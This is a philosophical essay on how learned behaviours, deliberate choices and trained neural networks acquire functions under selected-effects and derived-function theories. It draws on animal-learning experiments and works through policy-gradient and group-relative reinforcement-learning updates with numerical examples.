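The two views therefore disagree about what fixes the function of a learned behaviour. For Garson, the function is the effect that led reward to strengthen the behaviour during the animal's life. On the derived-function view, it comes from the function of the learning mechanism, applied to the animal's circumstances. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2011) quote a 1990 passage in which Millikan writes that a biological purpose, even one derived through learning, "must ultimately derive its content from the details of our evolutionary history".

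On both views, a hungry rat's lever pressing has the function of getting food. Pressing produced pellets, the pellets made the rat press more, and getting food is the sort of result that the learning mechanism evolved to repeat. The two views can imply different functions if any of these conditions changes. For example, the reward may not be something the mechanism evolved to obtain, as when a rat works for saccharin, which is sweet but doesn't nourish it.

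The two accounts also differ when the behaviour never caused the reward. For example, a rat might turn left more often because a clock happened to deliver its first pellets during left turns. Reward can't have selected the turn for getting food. But the conditioning mechanism produced the turning in roughly its normal way, so on Millikan's account the turning can have the derived function of getting food, much as a false belief has the function of a belief. This fits the common description of such behaviour as superstitious, which implies that the rat is doing something that doesn't work.

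These functions are compatible. Garson and Papineau allow that a trait shaped by reward can have a function from each source. Millikan's definition also allows a learned behaviour to have a direct function as well, if one instance of it really is a copy of another. In *The Language–Thought Partnership*, Millikan (2001) rejects as a misunderstanding the idea that, on her theory, all proper functions come from the selection of genes. A press can have the function of getting food for two separate reasons: food strengthened this rat's pressing, and rats evolved to repeat what feeds them. The duplicate rat's press could have that function only for the first reason, because its learning mechanism has no function to pass on.

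## Whether deliberate choice is a form of selection

In operant conditioning, an animal acts first and the reward comes afterwards. People can also deliberate, which means choosing between options by judging their expected results before trying them. A driver who is late for work may think of two routes, expect a traffic jam on the main road, and take the back road. The purpose of taking the back road is clearly to get to work on time. If deliberation is a kind of selection among ideas, the selected effects theory could explain this purpose in the same way it explains the purposes of hearts and lever presses.

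### Goblot's argument

The French philosopher of science Edmond Goblot argued for this view in papers from 1899 and 1900, about eighty years before Neander and Millikan published their theories. Garson credits him with an early version of the selected effects theory that was bolder than any defended since.

Goblot began with a puzzle about physiology. A red blood cell binds oxygen, carbon monoxide and nitrogen dioxide, but only binding oxygen is its function, because that is what the cell is made for. Physiologists distrusted this way of talking because it seemed to make an effect explain its own cause, which sounded almost mystical. Yet Goblot thought nobody could do physiology without it. He left the puzzle unsolved in the 1899 paper, which ends with the words "to be continued".

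In his 1900 paper, Goblot solves the puzzle with natural selection. When a flower first happened to attract insects with nectar, this was useful to it but was not yet what its nectar glands were for. Attracting insects became their purpose once selection had spread the glands through the whole species because they attracted insects. Goblot then extends the idea to intelligent purpose. "All finality, intelligent or not, is a choice between possibilities", he writes, using "finality" to mean purposiveness. Natural selection tries the possibilities out, while an intelligent being judges them beforehand, which is quicker and takes less effort. Goblot sees no deeper difference between the two. His examples of intelligent choice are ordinary human deliberation and Leibniz's God, who compares all the possible worlds and creates the best one.

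Goblot never sets the argument out in full, but on Garson's reading it goes roughly like this:

1. A thing's function is an effect that helps to explain why the thing exists.
2. An effect can explain this without any miracle if the thing came to exist, in preference to other possibilities, because of the advantage of having that effect.
3. In natural selection, a new variant is a possible feature of the species, and it becomes an actual feature because of its advantage.
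4. In deliberation, an idea is a possible act or object, and it becomes an actual one because of its advantage.
5. So natural selection and deliberation are two forms of one process, and their products have functions in the same sense.

The third step can be consistent with the fact that natural selection sorts actual organisms, not possible ones. When the first butterfly with eyespots on its wings appeared, eyespots were still only a possible feature of its species, even though the butterfly was an actual animal. Garson accepts this unusual description of natural selection but objects to treating the advantage in the fourth step as the same kind of thing as the advantage in the third.

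### Testing ideas instead of acts

Other philosophers have seen the same similarity without drawing Goblot's conclusion. Wimsatt, for example, kept selection out of the meaning of "function". In *Function, Organization, and Selection*, a talk from 1970, Wimsatt suggests that common principles may apply to organisms, to learning systems and to societies that evolve by selection. An organism's adaptations serve one another in a hierarchy, much as means serve ends in human decisions. Wimsatt also warns that it is usually a mistake to force what happens at one level too quickly into categories designed for a lower level.

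The best-known version is Daniel Dennett's in *Kinds of Minds*, which arranges creatures in a "Tower of Generate-and-Test". Darwinian creatures, at the bottom, adapt only through mutation and natural selection. Skinnerian creatures also learn by trial and error during their lives, like the rat at the lever. Popperian creatures can test a behaviour in their heads and discard it if it turns out badly. Dennett named them after Karl Popper, who said that this ability lets our theories die in our place. Gregorian creatures, on the fourth level, use language and other social tools to benefit from others' discoveries.

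Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, argues that Dennett sometimes makes it too easy to count as Popperian. Dennett includes any creature that uses information from its surroundings to filter which new behaviours it tries, including fish. But an animal could do that through classical conditioning alone, which involves no selection among options. Internal selection requires a process in the animal that works out the consequences of each option and rejects the bad ones. People can do this. Godfrey-Smith thinks it is unclear whether any other animals can, though some birds and mammals may. Experiments on whether rats act on the outcomes they expect bear on the question.

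He also rejects Dennett's more general claim that all adaptive improvement comes from generating and testing options. Classical conditioning improves behaviour by tracking which events go together, and it probably evolved before trial-and-error learning.

Causal understanding may be another exception. Suppose an animal sees the wind shake a branch and fruit fall, and realises that it could shake the branch itself. In 2014 Alex Taylor and colleagues gave New Caledonian crows and two-year-old children a puzzle box that posed this kind of problem. The children solved it, but the crows didn't. Godfrey-Smith leaves open whether this sort of understanding always involves trying out actions in imagination. If a child can go straight from seeing how the box works to the right action, the child hasn't selected that action from among rival ideas. The action would still have a purpose, so not every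 intelligent purpose would come from competition among ideas.

### Design with and without competition

Philip Kitcher's *Function and Design* tries to unify functions through design rather than selection. Kitcher holds that a thing's function is what it is designed to do, and that design comes from either people's intentions or natural selection. He allows the link with intention to be indirect. Suppose someone building a machine hasn't noticed that two of its parts need to be connected, and a small screw accidentally falls into the gap and connects them. Nobody intended the screw to do anything, but Kitcher says its function is to connect the parts, because the builder intended the machine to work and it can't work without the connection.

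Nobody chose this screw over other screws, so Goblot's theory gives it no function of its own. Griffiths would also disagree with Kitcher. He denies that a part has a proper function if it contributes to a machine only by accident, because the contribution doesn't explain why the part is there. That seems right about the moment when the screw falls in. But if the builder later finds the screw and leaves it in place because it makes the connection, its contribution does explain why it is still there.

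Garson objects that Kitcher never says what design is, apart from its two supposed forms. People literally design things, but natural selection does so only metaphorically, so using the same word for both doesn't show that they are one kind of process.

Griffiths makes more use of competition. A designer thinks of several possible designs and chooses between them by what each seems able to do. Griffiths calls this competition hypothetical because most of the designs are never built. As in evolution, only some alternatives are available. The winged keel, a modern addition to racing yachts, was not among the ideas Maori canoe designers were choosing between.

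Griffiths's most difficult case is the tapered tail on some old racing cars. The tail was for reducing drag, but it didn't, and neither did the earlier designs it developed from, because they all relied on a false theory. It is hard to see how selection could have favoured the tail for an effect that none of these designs had. He answers that the designs competed in an imaginary environment made up of the designer's beliefs, where the tail did reduce drag.

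Griffiths denies that a single concept of function covers both organisms and artifacts, because a designer can choose a trait for something it has never done, and natural selection cannot. Suppose pigeon breeders choose birds with long tails because they wrongly believe that long tails make pigeons fly faster. As a product of the breeders' design, the tail is for flying faster. Its biological function is to fool people into thinking it useful, because that is what led the breeders to favour it. Griffiths still thinks that both kinds of function are purposive because of selection, provided that "selection" includes competition between ideas.

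He also holds that an artifact's intended use is its function only because serving that use makes people likely to reproduce the artifact. Bamford (2021), in *Function and forethought in design*, replies that many artifacts, such as the Sydney Opera House, are not meant to be reproduced. The opera house is also a problem for Goblot, because Jørn Utzon's design won a competition in which the losing entries were designs for an opera house too, so winning can't be what gave his design its purpose. Likewise, the driver's rejected plan to take the main road was also a plan for getting to work. Natural selection, by contrast, never gives a function to a variant that loses from the start.

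### The first corkscrew

Garson's objection to Goblot begins with a corkscrew that the Reverend Samuel Henshall invented in 1795. Garson treats it as the first corkscrew. It was only the first to be patented, but the argument applies to whichever corkscrew came first. The first corkscrew was for opening bottles as soon as it existed, though no corkscrew had ever opened one. On the selected effects theory, an effect can be a function only if things of that kind have had it in the past. So the first corkscrew didn't get its function from selection in the sense the theory requires.

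Goblot could say that the selection took place in the inventor's mind. Garson thinks this reply equivocates on "selection for an advantage". Natural selection favours a trait because of an advantage it has actually given, whereas an inventor favours an idea because of an advantage it is expected to give, and an expected advantage is not a kind of real advantage. The third and fourth steps of Goblot's argument are therefore about different things, and the fifth doesn't follow from them. Goblot obscures the difference by saying that the process always begins with "the appearance of an advantage". In a species, this means that an advantage comes into existence, but in deliberation it means that someone believes there is one, perhaps wrongly.

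Garson allows that inventors often run through alternatives in their heads, as Dennett's Popperian creatures do, but he denies that this is why their inventions have functions. He cites Wimsatt's argument that God could have made things with functions without trying anything out, even in thought. Goblot could answer that even this God chose one possibility over another. But then "selection" would mean only doing something for a reason, and calling deliberation selection would no longer explain how deliberate acts get their purposes.

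One way to avoid the objection is to deny that the first corkscrew had a proper function. Bamford reports that the philosopher Beth Preston takes this position about new artifacts in general. Similarly, Parsons (2011) argues that buildings get their functions from success in the marketplace, not from their architects' intentions. Bamford's example of the fire escape makes this hard to believe. In nineteenth-century New York, the law required fire escapes on many tenements. Tenants dried washing and slept on them, and many of the escapes were blocked or too badly built to use in a fire. They were still for escaping from fires, and builders kept adding them because the law required a means of escape, not because tenants needed somewhere to dry their washing.

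Garson's conclusion may seem to conflict with his own argument from parity, because deliberation appears to meet all three demands on a theory of function. The drive along the back road is for getting to work, not for the view, and if a flood has closed the road, the drive fails to serve that purpose. The purpose also explains why the drive happens. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* points out that the intention behind an artifact is a cause of its being there, and the same is true of an act.

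But the explanation in this case refers to the result the driver expected, and it would be just as good if no drive along that road had ever got anyone to work on time. The argument from parity therefore supports the view that deliberation gives acts purposes, but not the view that it does so by selecting them for their effects. Garson accepts that artifacts have functions, and thinks these functions depend on a relation between the artifact and someone's mental states. He also thinks philosophers should stop looking for one theory that covers both artifacts and organisms.

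### What an inner evaluation selects

Deliberating is a real process in the driver's brain, and this weakens the objection, which is most convincing if nothing real happens until the driver sets off. Suppose that thinking of the back road produces a favourable judgement and thinking of the main road an unfavourable one, so the driver keeps the first plan and drops the second. The first plan has then outlasted the second because of an effect it actually had. The plans also compete, since the driver can follow only one. This looks like differential retention within a population, which on Garson's own theory is enough to give a function.

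If so, however, the plan gets the wrong function. Its actual effect was to make the driver judge it favourably, so its function would be to win the driver's approval. It would have performed that function even if the road had turned out to be under water. Similarly, the long tail of Griffiths's pigeons impressed the breeders but never made a pigeon fly faster. Inner selection therefore does involve a real effect, but not the effect that the act is for.

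A defender of Goblot might reply that rewarded behaviour has the same problem. Food strengthens a rat's pressing through signals in its brain, possibly bursts of dopamine, so perhaps the function of pressing is only to produce those signals. But pressing produces the signals by actually getting food, and without the food it would not have been strengthened. When the driver chooses the back road, the plan is judged favourably because of the thought of arriving on time, not the arrival itself, and the driver can have that thought even about a road that leads nowhere.

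This also explains why some deliberate choices involve selection of the ordinary kind. If the driver prefers the back road because it was quick last week, an actual quick journey helped cause today's choice. Testing a prototype can have the same result. The philosopher Françoise Longy argues that a new device can get a selected function from laboratory tests, because the tests depend on the device's real effects. In her example, engineers crash-test several triggers for car airbags, and one called M12 does best.

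Bamford objects that the engineers tested M12 because it was already meant to trigger airbags, so its function can't have come from the test. This seems right about its first function, though the test could have given it a second one for a separate reason. Bamford also objects that people have to infer from the laboratory how the device will behave on the road. This objection is weaker, because M12 did trigger an airbag there. But a successful test is an actual trial, and Goblot needed a choice made before any trial. For an act that nobody has tried, the inner evaluation is still a forecast.

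### Deliberate acts with derived functions

Millikan's theory can explain what a deliberately chosen act is for without treating deliberation as selection. In her 1984 book, which Bamford quotes, she says that the functions designers intend for their tools are, in all cases, derived proper functions of those tools. The first corkscrew therefore had a function before it opened anything, and the tail of the racing car had one it could never perform.

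Deliberate acts can get functions in the same way. Suppose the human capacity to deliberate evolved because it produced acts that achieved people's aims, and this usually helped them to survive and have children. Its function is then to produce whatever act will achieve the person's aim. When the driver aims to be at work by nine and judges that the back road is quickest, the capacity produces a drive along the back road. The drive has the derived function of getting the driver to work by nine, just as a chameleon's colour has the function of hiding it on its particular leaf.

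On this account, as on Garson's, functions depend on actual effects, but the relevant effects are in the history of the capacity to deliberate, not the history of the act. People's ancestors benefited from deliberating, so the drive can have a function even if the driver has never taken this road before. It can have one whether the driver considered two routes or only one, and the losing entries for the opera house can have functions as well as the winner. If the driver has forgotten that the road is closed, the drive still has its function but can't perform it.

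Bamford objects, correctly, that the explanation still depends mostly on intentions, since the drive gets its particular function from what the driver intended. Someone who wants to use functions to explain what intentions are about must then find a source for the intention's content that doesn't already assume it. Millikan looks for that source in the functions of the mechanisms that form beliefs and desires. If that part of her theory fails, we can still use derived functions to describe what deliberate acts are for, but we can't use them to explain purpose without taking some purposes for granted.

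The account also depends on how one describes the function of deliberation. It is better described as helping people to achieve their aims, which in turn helped them to have descendants. When a woman takes a contraceptive pill to avoid having a child, her act then has the function of preventing pregnancy, even though it doesn't lead to the descendants for which natural selection favoured deliberation. If deliberation were only for increasing the number of her descendants, her act would seem to go against the function of the capacity that produced it.

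An accidental duplicate of the driver would compare the two routes in the same way, but its capacity to deliberate wouldn't have evolved. On Millikan's account, its first drive would therefore not be for anything. This is harder to accept than the claim that its heart has no function, because the duplicate seems to know why it is taking the back road. Selection among its ideas wouldn't help, since that would only give its plan the function of winning the duplicate's approval. But if deliberating kept bringing the duplicate good results, and it therefore came to deliberate more and act on impulse less, then on Garson's theory its deliberating could acquire the function of bringing those results. Its later choices could then have derived functions, even choices it had never tried before.

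## How far learning is gradual trial and error

Some learning doesn't fit the usual picture of learning by reward, in which an animal does various things more or less at random and reward slowly increases whichever of them pay off. That picture makes learning look a lot like natural selection. Rats can also learn their way around a maze that has no food in it, and they can learn to avoid a taste after a single bad experience. They will even press a lever less once they have come to dislike the food it delivers, before any press has had a bad result. A selected effects theorist can accept all this, because the theory allows learning to be fast and non-random. It requires only that the behaviour had some effect in the past, and that this effect explains why the animal still does it. In some of these cases, though, such an effect is hard to find.

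### Thorndike and Skinner

Appalachian State University's *Thorndike's Law of Effect* reproduces Thorndike's 1911 statement of the law. Satisfaction strengthens the connection between a situation and the responses it accompanies or closely follows. Discomfort weakens the connection, and greater satisfaction or discomfort has a larger effect. The food used as a reward is not part of the connection. The psychologist Eliot Hearst explains that Thorndike's animals came to "feel like" making a certain response in a certain place, without coming to expect anything.

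In *Selection by Consequences*, Skinner (1981) compares operant conditioning with evolution. Natural selection shapes species, reinforcement shapes the behaviour of individuals, and a third kind of selection shapes cultures through the effects of their practices on the group. Skinner calls operant conditioning "selection in progress" because it is the only one of the three that happens fast enough to watch. Natural selection and reinforcement can also produce the same behaviour. Ducklings have an evolved tendency to move towards large moving objects, and being close to such an object also reinforces whatever movement got them there, so a duckling follows its mother for both reasons.

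Skinner would not have said that a rat's lever pressing is for getting food. He writes that the consequences of operant behaviour are "not what the behavior is now for" but only resemble the earlier consequences that shaped it. He likewise says that a species does not have eyes "in order" to see better. His disagreement with Millikan is partly verbal, since she too relies on past effects rather than future ones. They differ more clearly about copying. For Skinner, reinforced behaviour is "transmitted" only in the sense that it stays in the individual's repertoire, which is closer to Garson's idea of retention.

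Skinner thought that learning by reinforcement is usually slow because "selection must wait upon variation" (*Cumulative Record*, B. F. Skinner Foundation). But he did not think the variation had to be random. A trainer can reward closer and closer approximations to a complicated act, and people can show or tell one another what to do. The consequences then determine whether the new behaviour lasts.

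In *Adaptive Behavior and Learning*, Staddon claims much more broadly that all purposive behaviour can be analysed into variation and selection. His example is a chess program in which one part generates possible moves and another evaluates them. Planning also counts as selection on this definition, so hardly any experiment could show that an animal learns in some other way. Staddon accepts that nobody can state the selection rules for learning as explicitly as the rule of natural selection. Thorndike's law is more specific, and experiments have shown that it is at best incomplete.

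### Learning a maze before finding food

In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put three groups of hungry rats through a maze with many dead ends, over 17 days. One group found food at the end every day, another never did, and the third did only from day 11. According to Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, the rats that always found food made steadily fewer errors, while those that never did improved only a little. The third group at first did no better than the rats that never found food, but its errors fell sharply on day 12. Ormrod (2008) notes that it later did better than the rats that had found food all along.

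Tolman concluded that the rats had been learning the layout all along and had no reason to show it until there was food. This is called latent learning. His opponents explained behaviour by connections between stimuli and responses. Their favourite analogy, according to *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, was a telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to outgoing ones. If reward makes these connections, the rats should have learned very little during ten days without food in the maze.

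One possible reply is that the rats did get a reward. *Tell me why* mentions that getting out of the maze was itself a small reward. If the experimenter always lifts a rat out at the end of the maze, that reward could strengthen the turns that lead there.

A later experiment by Karn and Munn, described in Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, partly tests this reply. Some rats explored a maze for five days, and each trial ended when they reached the still-empty spot where food would later be. Others explored for the same length of time, but the experimenters removed them from arbitrary places. Once food was introduced, the rats whose trials had ended at the food's location learned fastest, as one would expect if removal was a reward. But the rats removed from arbitrary places also learned faster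 than rats that had never explored the maze. Removal could hardly have rewarded them for going the right way, so they must have learned something useful without that reward.

### Which cues go with illness

In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling published an experiment on what rats learn to avoid. Thirsty rats licked a spout that gave them saccharin-flavoured water, and each lick also set off a light and a noise. The experimenters made some of the rats ill, with radiation or an injection of lithium, and gave others an electric shock to the feet. After several such trials they tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been ill mainly avoided the taste, while the shocked rats mainly avoided the light and noise. This result made it hard to believe that the laws of learning were the same for every kind of behaviour, as many psychologists had assumed when they hoped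 to discover them all by studying lever presses and pecks.

The shocked rats learned more about the light and noise, so this can't be because tastes are easier to learn about in general. It also can't be because illness is a stronger punishment than shock. Garcia (1981) reports the same pattern in a second experiment, in which the cues were the size and taste of food pellets.

However, Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, points out that the original experiment had no control groups. Perhaps illness just makes rats wary of new tastes for a while, and shock makes them wary of new sights and sounds, without the rats learning any association. Miller and Domjan found in 1981 that both effects exist but are brief. The effect of shock was gone within five minutes, and that of illness within six hours.

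They then designed an experiment in which such effects could not explain the result. Each rat licked a spout that produced either a flash of light or the taste of saccharin, and then received a shock, an injection of lithium that made it ill, or a harmless injection of salt water. This pairing happened only once. The next day, the shock and lithium groups each received the other treatment. By the test on day six, the rats in these groups had all experienced both treatments, and differed only in which one had followed the light or the taste. Rats almost completely stopped drinking if the light had come before the shock or the taste before the illness. The other two combinations had no detectable effect.

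Animals don't learn equally well about every consequence of what they do. Thorndike's requirement that satisfaction or discomfort closely follow the behaviour is also too strict for tastes, because rats can learn to avoid a taste they encountered four to six hours before becoming ill. But none of this makes learning unlike natural selection, which can also work only with the variation that a species' biology makes available.

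Evolved tendencies can also interfere with reward. Keller and Marian Breland, former students of Skinner's, trained animals for amusement parks and found that some of them drifted away from the behaviour that earned them food. One raccoon, for example, was supposed to drop coins into a container but kept rubbing them together instead. Getting the reward can't be the function of the rubbing, because the rubbing persisted even though it delayed the reward.

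### Smooth averages and sudden learning

Textbook graphs of learning usually rise smoothly. Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam argued in *The Learning Curve* (2004) that this is often a product of averaging across animals. Suppose ten rats each go overnight from no lever presses to twenty a minute, one rat a night for ten nights. The group's average then rises by two presses a minute each day, although no rat learned gradually. In several common experiments, the researchers found that an individual animal's performance often jumped from the untrained level to nearly the trained level.

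These results need careful interpretation, because several of the experiments involved classical conditioning, in which reward doesn't select the behaviour. In one procedure, for instance, a pigeon starts to peck at a light that comes on before food, even though the food arrives whether it pecks or not. But the researchers also found abrupt changes in mazes, where the reward depends on what the animal does.

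An abrupt change in behaviour could have a gradual cause. Each reward might slightly strengthen some connection in the brain that has no visible effect until it passes a threshold. Gallistel and colleagues accept this possibility, but point out that the learning curve would then show very little about how the connection grows. They suggest that the animal may instead accumulate evidence and start to respond when it has enough. In either case, if a rat suddenly begins to press a lever because earlier presses produced food, the food explains the pressing as well as it would if the change had taken a week.

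### Pressing for food the rat no longer wants

Thorndike's law has a further testable consequence. If food merely strengthens a connection between the lever and the act of pressing, a rat that later comes to dislike the food should keep pressing as before, at least until it presses and gets the food again.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. They then gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for and the other group an aversion to the free food. In the test, the rats could press the lever but got no food, so they couldn't learn from receiving the disliked food that pressing had become unpleasant.

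The rats that had come to dislike the food they worked for pressed less than those that had come to dislike the other food. A further test showed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so the difference came from the connection between pressing and the food it produced. Adams and Dickinson found the same result in a second experiment, in which the two foods alternated within each session. The rats must have learned something about what pressing produced, and this affected their behaviour when the food's value changed. This is also a problem for Skinner, who thought that reinforcement simply changes people and denied that they store information about it and retrieve it later.

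But the rats did not stop pressing completely, and Dickinson later suggested that the remaining presses were habits. In this research, an action is goal-directed if it depends on what the animal knows the action produces and on how much the animal currently wants that result. A habit is a response that the situation triggers regardless of the result's current value. A fast, practised action can still be goal-directed in this sense, although people also use "habit" for anything they do quickly and without thinking.

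In 1982 Adams tested whether practice turns goal-directed actions into habits. Rats that had earned food for 100 presses pressed less after the experimenters devalued the food, whereas rats that had earned food for 500 presses did not. This became the standard account of how habits form, but later results have been mixed. In 1985 Colwill and Rescorla found that rats' responding remained sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. Producing habits in people through longer training has also been difficult, and in 2018 de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts.

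Rats trained on interval schedules tend to be less sensitive to devaluation than rats trained on ratio schedules. On a ratio schedule, food depends on the number of presses, so an animal that presses faster gets more. On an interval schedule, the first press after some time has passed brings food, so pressing faster makes less difference. Rats on interval schedules may be less sensitive because they experience a weaker connection between how much they press and how much food they get. The number of rewarded presses is therefore a poor guide to whether an animal still responds to the value of the food.

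### Model-free and model-based learning

Computer scientists make a related distinction between two kinds of reinforcement learning. A model-free learner uses its experience to adjust its policy, or its estimates of how good each action is, without learning what each action leads to. A model-based learner also learns a model of how its actions change its surroundings and uses it to decide what to do. The usual trade-off, as Menezes and colleagues describe it, is that model-free learning needs a lot of experience and has to start adjusting again when conditions change, while model-based learning needs less experience but more computation, and errors in the model can build up.

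In 2005 Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that the brain uses both model-free learning, which produces habits, and model-based learning, which produces goal-directed action. This would explain the devaluation results. A model-free rat has stored only that pressing is good, so making the food unpleasant doesn't affect its pressing until it presses and gets the food again. A model-based rat has stored that pressing leads to food, so it can take into account that the food is now unpleasant.

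But an animal could also pass this test without planning ahead step by step. It could use what is called a successor representation, which records how often the animal can expect to visit each place after making a particular move, given how it usually behaves. Later visits count for less than earlier ones. The value of making move *a* from place *s* is then

Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, s′, a) R(s′).

Here M(s, s′, a) is the expected number of visits to place s′, discounted for delay, R(s′) is the reward at s′, and the sum is over all places. Suppose that turning left at a junction leads to 0.6 expected visits to the goal box and turning right leads to 0.2. If there is no reward anywhere, both turns have a value of zero. If food worth 5 then appears in the box, turning left is worth 3 and turning right is worth 1 as soon as the animal learns that the food is there, because it already knows how to get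 to the box.

Menezes and colleagues simulated latent learning this way, using a neural network to estimate the expected visits. Their program explored a maze for 50 trials without reward, then had 50 more with a reward at the goal. It learned faster than a program that had not explored. As in Karn and Munn's experiment, exploration helped most when each trial ended at the future goal. The program got no reward for reaching that place while exploring, so the real rats' advantage need not have come from the pleasure of leaving the maze. But the comparison was not entirely even, because when trials ended at a fixed place, the researchers also made the program repeatedly replay the experience of staying at the goal, to imitate the time that real rats spend shut in the goal box.

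### When a past effect explains the behaviour

These experiments show that Thorndike's law is not a complete account of learning. Animals learn without any obvious reward, learn some connections much more easily than others, and sometimes take account of what their actions will produce. People also learn a great deal from what others tell them, as Kingsbury argues in *Learning and Selection*. But on the selected effects theory, whether a behaviour has a function depends on whether one of its past effects explains why the animal still does it.

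Learning from a single reward can meet this requirement. If one press brings food and the rat presses again as a result, the first press had an effect that explains the second. Hull and colleagues define selection as repeated cycles, so they would presumably require more than one rewarded press. Garson's theory requires only that the food strengthened pressing over the other things the rat could have done. The first press would still have no function of this kind, because no earlier press had produced anything.

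A rat can learn to avoid a taste in a single trial, rather than by gradual trial and error. It drinks sweet water, becomes ill and refuses sweet water the next time. The illness explains the refusal, but refusing has not yet done the rat any good. By contrast, the dark wings of peppered moths had already hidden earlier moths from birds. Even if we say that illness selected against drinking sweet water and so left the rat's other behaviour in place, we haven't identified any past benefit of refusing. In the experiments, the illness came from lithium that the experimenters had injected, not from the water.

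Millikan's derived functions fit this case much better. The mechanism that makes rats avoid such tastes presumably evolved because it stopped their ancestors from eating the same poison twice. So even the rat's first refusal can have the function of protecting it from poison, although this particular water was harmless.

In Tolman and Honzik's experiment, the rats that first found food on day 11 ran to the food on day 12 with few errors. That food helps explain why they headed for the end of the maze, so getting food can be a direct function of running there. The food does much less to explain how they avoided the dead ends, which they had learned about while exploring without food. Their knowledge of the layout could have a derived function if the capacity to learn from exploration evolved because it helped animals find their way to things they needed.

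The problem would be clearer if a rat took a route it had never taken before. In the 1940s, Tolman and colleagues tested for this with the "sunburst" maze. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis, describes how they trained 56 rats to reach food along a path with several right-angled turns, then blocked that path and offered new ones. Tolman reported that 36% of the rats chose the path that led most directly to where the food had been. But the meta-analysis finds that this result replicates poorly and that there is little evidence of rats taking shortcuts. A lamp also stood behind the food during training, so some of the original rats may have headed for the light. The sunburst maze is therefore weak evidence that rats can work out new routes, though this doesn't cast doubt on latent learning, which needs only familiar ones.

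The theory has to count slightly different acts as the same behaviour, since no two lever presses are exactly alike. But if we describe behaviour too generally, everything a hungry animal does to get food counts as "doing what gets food", and the requirement of a past effect excludes almost nothing. Even a new shortcut could count as something that had worked before, namely going to the place with food. A reasonable limit is to count only the tendency that the earlier reward changed. If food made a rat more likely to follow one path, it did not thereby select a different path that the rat later worked out from its knowledge of the layout. The new route would need a derived function, like a driver's choice of an untried road.

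A lever press still meets the requirement after its reward has been devalued. Suppose a rat keeps pressing out of habit after it has come to dislike the pellets. It presses because earlier presses produced pellets, so the presses still have the function of getting pellets. If the dispenser is working, they also perform that function, although the rat no longer wants the pellets.

A goal-directed press can have the same function as a habitual one. The rat learned what pressing does from earlier pellets, and it wouldn't be pressing now if it hadn't. Its expectation of food also helps explain the press, but that expectation came from food that pressing really produced. If the rat had instead formed the expectation by watching another rat, its first press would have no such history, even if it wanted the food just as much. The selected effects theory can therefore assign the same function to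 a habit and to a goal-directed action. The devaluation test can distinguish them only because it measures whether the animal's behaviour still depends on wanting the result, not what function the behaviour has.

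## Whether training a neural network is selection of this kind

A rat's lever pressing can have a function because earlier presses produced food, and that food explains why the rat presses now. Engineers reward neural networks too, and because they write the training program, they know exactly what happens between a reward and the behaviour that follows. Training is selection only if some items vary, they have actual effects, and some are copied or retained because of those effects. Garson also requires the items to form a population whose members affect one another's chances of being copied or retained.

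Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, compares training with natural selection. A single network corresponds to the population, and its dispositions, or combinations of its weights (the adjustable numbers that determine what it does), correspond to traits. Feedback on the network's outputs determines which features last. Butlin follows Shea in holding that a feature has the function of producing whatever effect led feedback to stabilise it. Shea's account does not require a feature to be copied or to have rivals, so it applies quite easily to trained networks. Garson's and Millikan's conditions are stricter, and whether training meets them depends on the method.

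### One step of reinforcement learning

In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the policy-gradient method, the network picks an output at random according to its policy and receives a reward. The training program then changes the weights by this rule:

change in weights = learning rate × (reward − baseline) × gradient of the log-probability of the output

For each weight, the gradient gives how fast the logarithm of the output's probability would rise if that weight increased slightly. The learning rate sets the size of the step. The update makes an output more likely if its reward is above the baseline, which is often an average of rewards, and less likely if its reward is below it.

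Suppose a network has two outputs, A and B, with weights *a* and *b*, and the probability of A is e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*). Both weights start at 0, so each output has a probability of 50%. The network happens to produce A and gets a reward of 1. The gradient is 0.5 for *a* and −0.5 for *b*. With a baseline of 0 and a learning rate of 1, the weights become 0.5 and −0.5, and the probability of A rises to about 73%. A second rewarded A would raise it to about 82%.

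This step meets two of the conditions easily. The outputs vary, and A actually received a reward. The reward also explains the change, because with a reward of 0 the weights would not have changed. But nothing has copied A, and B still has a probability of 27%. Garson has to count becoming stronger as being retained, as with the rat, which still grooms sometimes.

The baseline affects whether training strengthens outputs by accident. Suppose the program gives a reward of 1 whatever the network does. With a baseline of 0, the probability of the first output still jumps to 73%, whichever output it is. Earning the reward can't be that output's function, because the output did nothing to bring the reward about, as with the rat whose pellets came from a clock. If the baseline is the average reward, which here is 1, the weights don't change at all. Engineers use baselines mainly to make training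 less erratic, but a good baseline also prevents this accidental strengthening.

The rule also works at a different speed from natural selection, although the same variant wins under both. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur 2026) gives the standard result that a variant with a small advantage *s* spreads at a rate of *s* × *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is its share of the population. Under the rule, if A earns 1 and B earns 0, then for a small learning rate the probability of A, *p*, rises on average by 2 × learning rate × *p*²(1 − *p*)² per step. Both rates are zero when *p* is zero, because neither process can favour something that never occurs. But a variant with a share of 1% spreads about 25 times more slowly than one with a share of 50% under natural selection, and about 640 times more slowly under this rule. Reinforcement learning is therefore particularly slow to reinforce good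 outputs that the network rarely produces.

### Answers that compete

Developers often train language models with a group-relative method, which the company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the program scores each one. It then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. This gives each answer's "advantage", which replaces (reward − baseline) in the rule.

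If four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The good answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. If three of the four answers are good, each good one gets only about +0.58. If all four are equally good, each gets an advantage of zero, and the program reinforces none of them.

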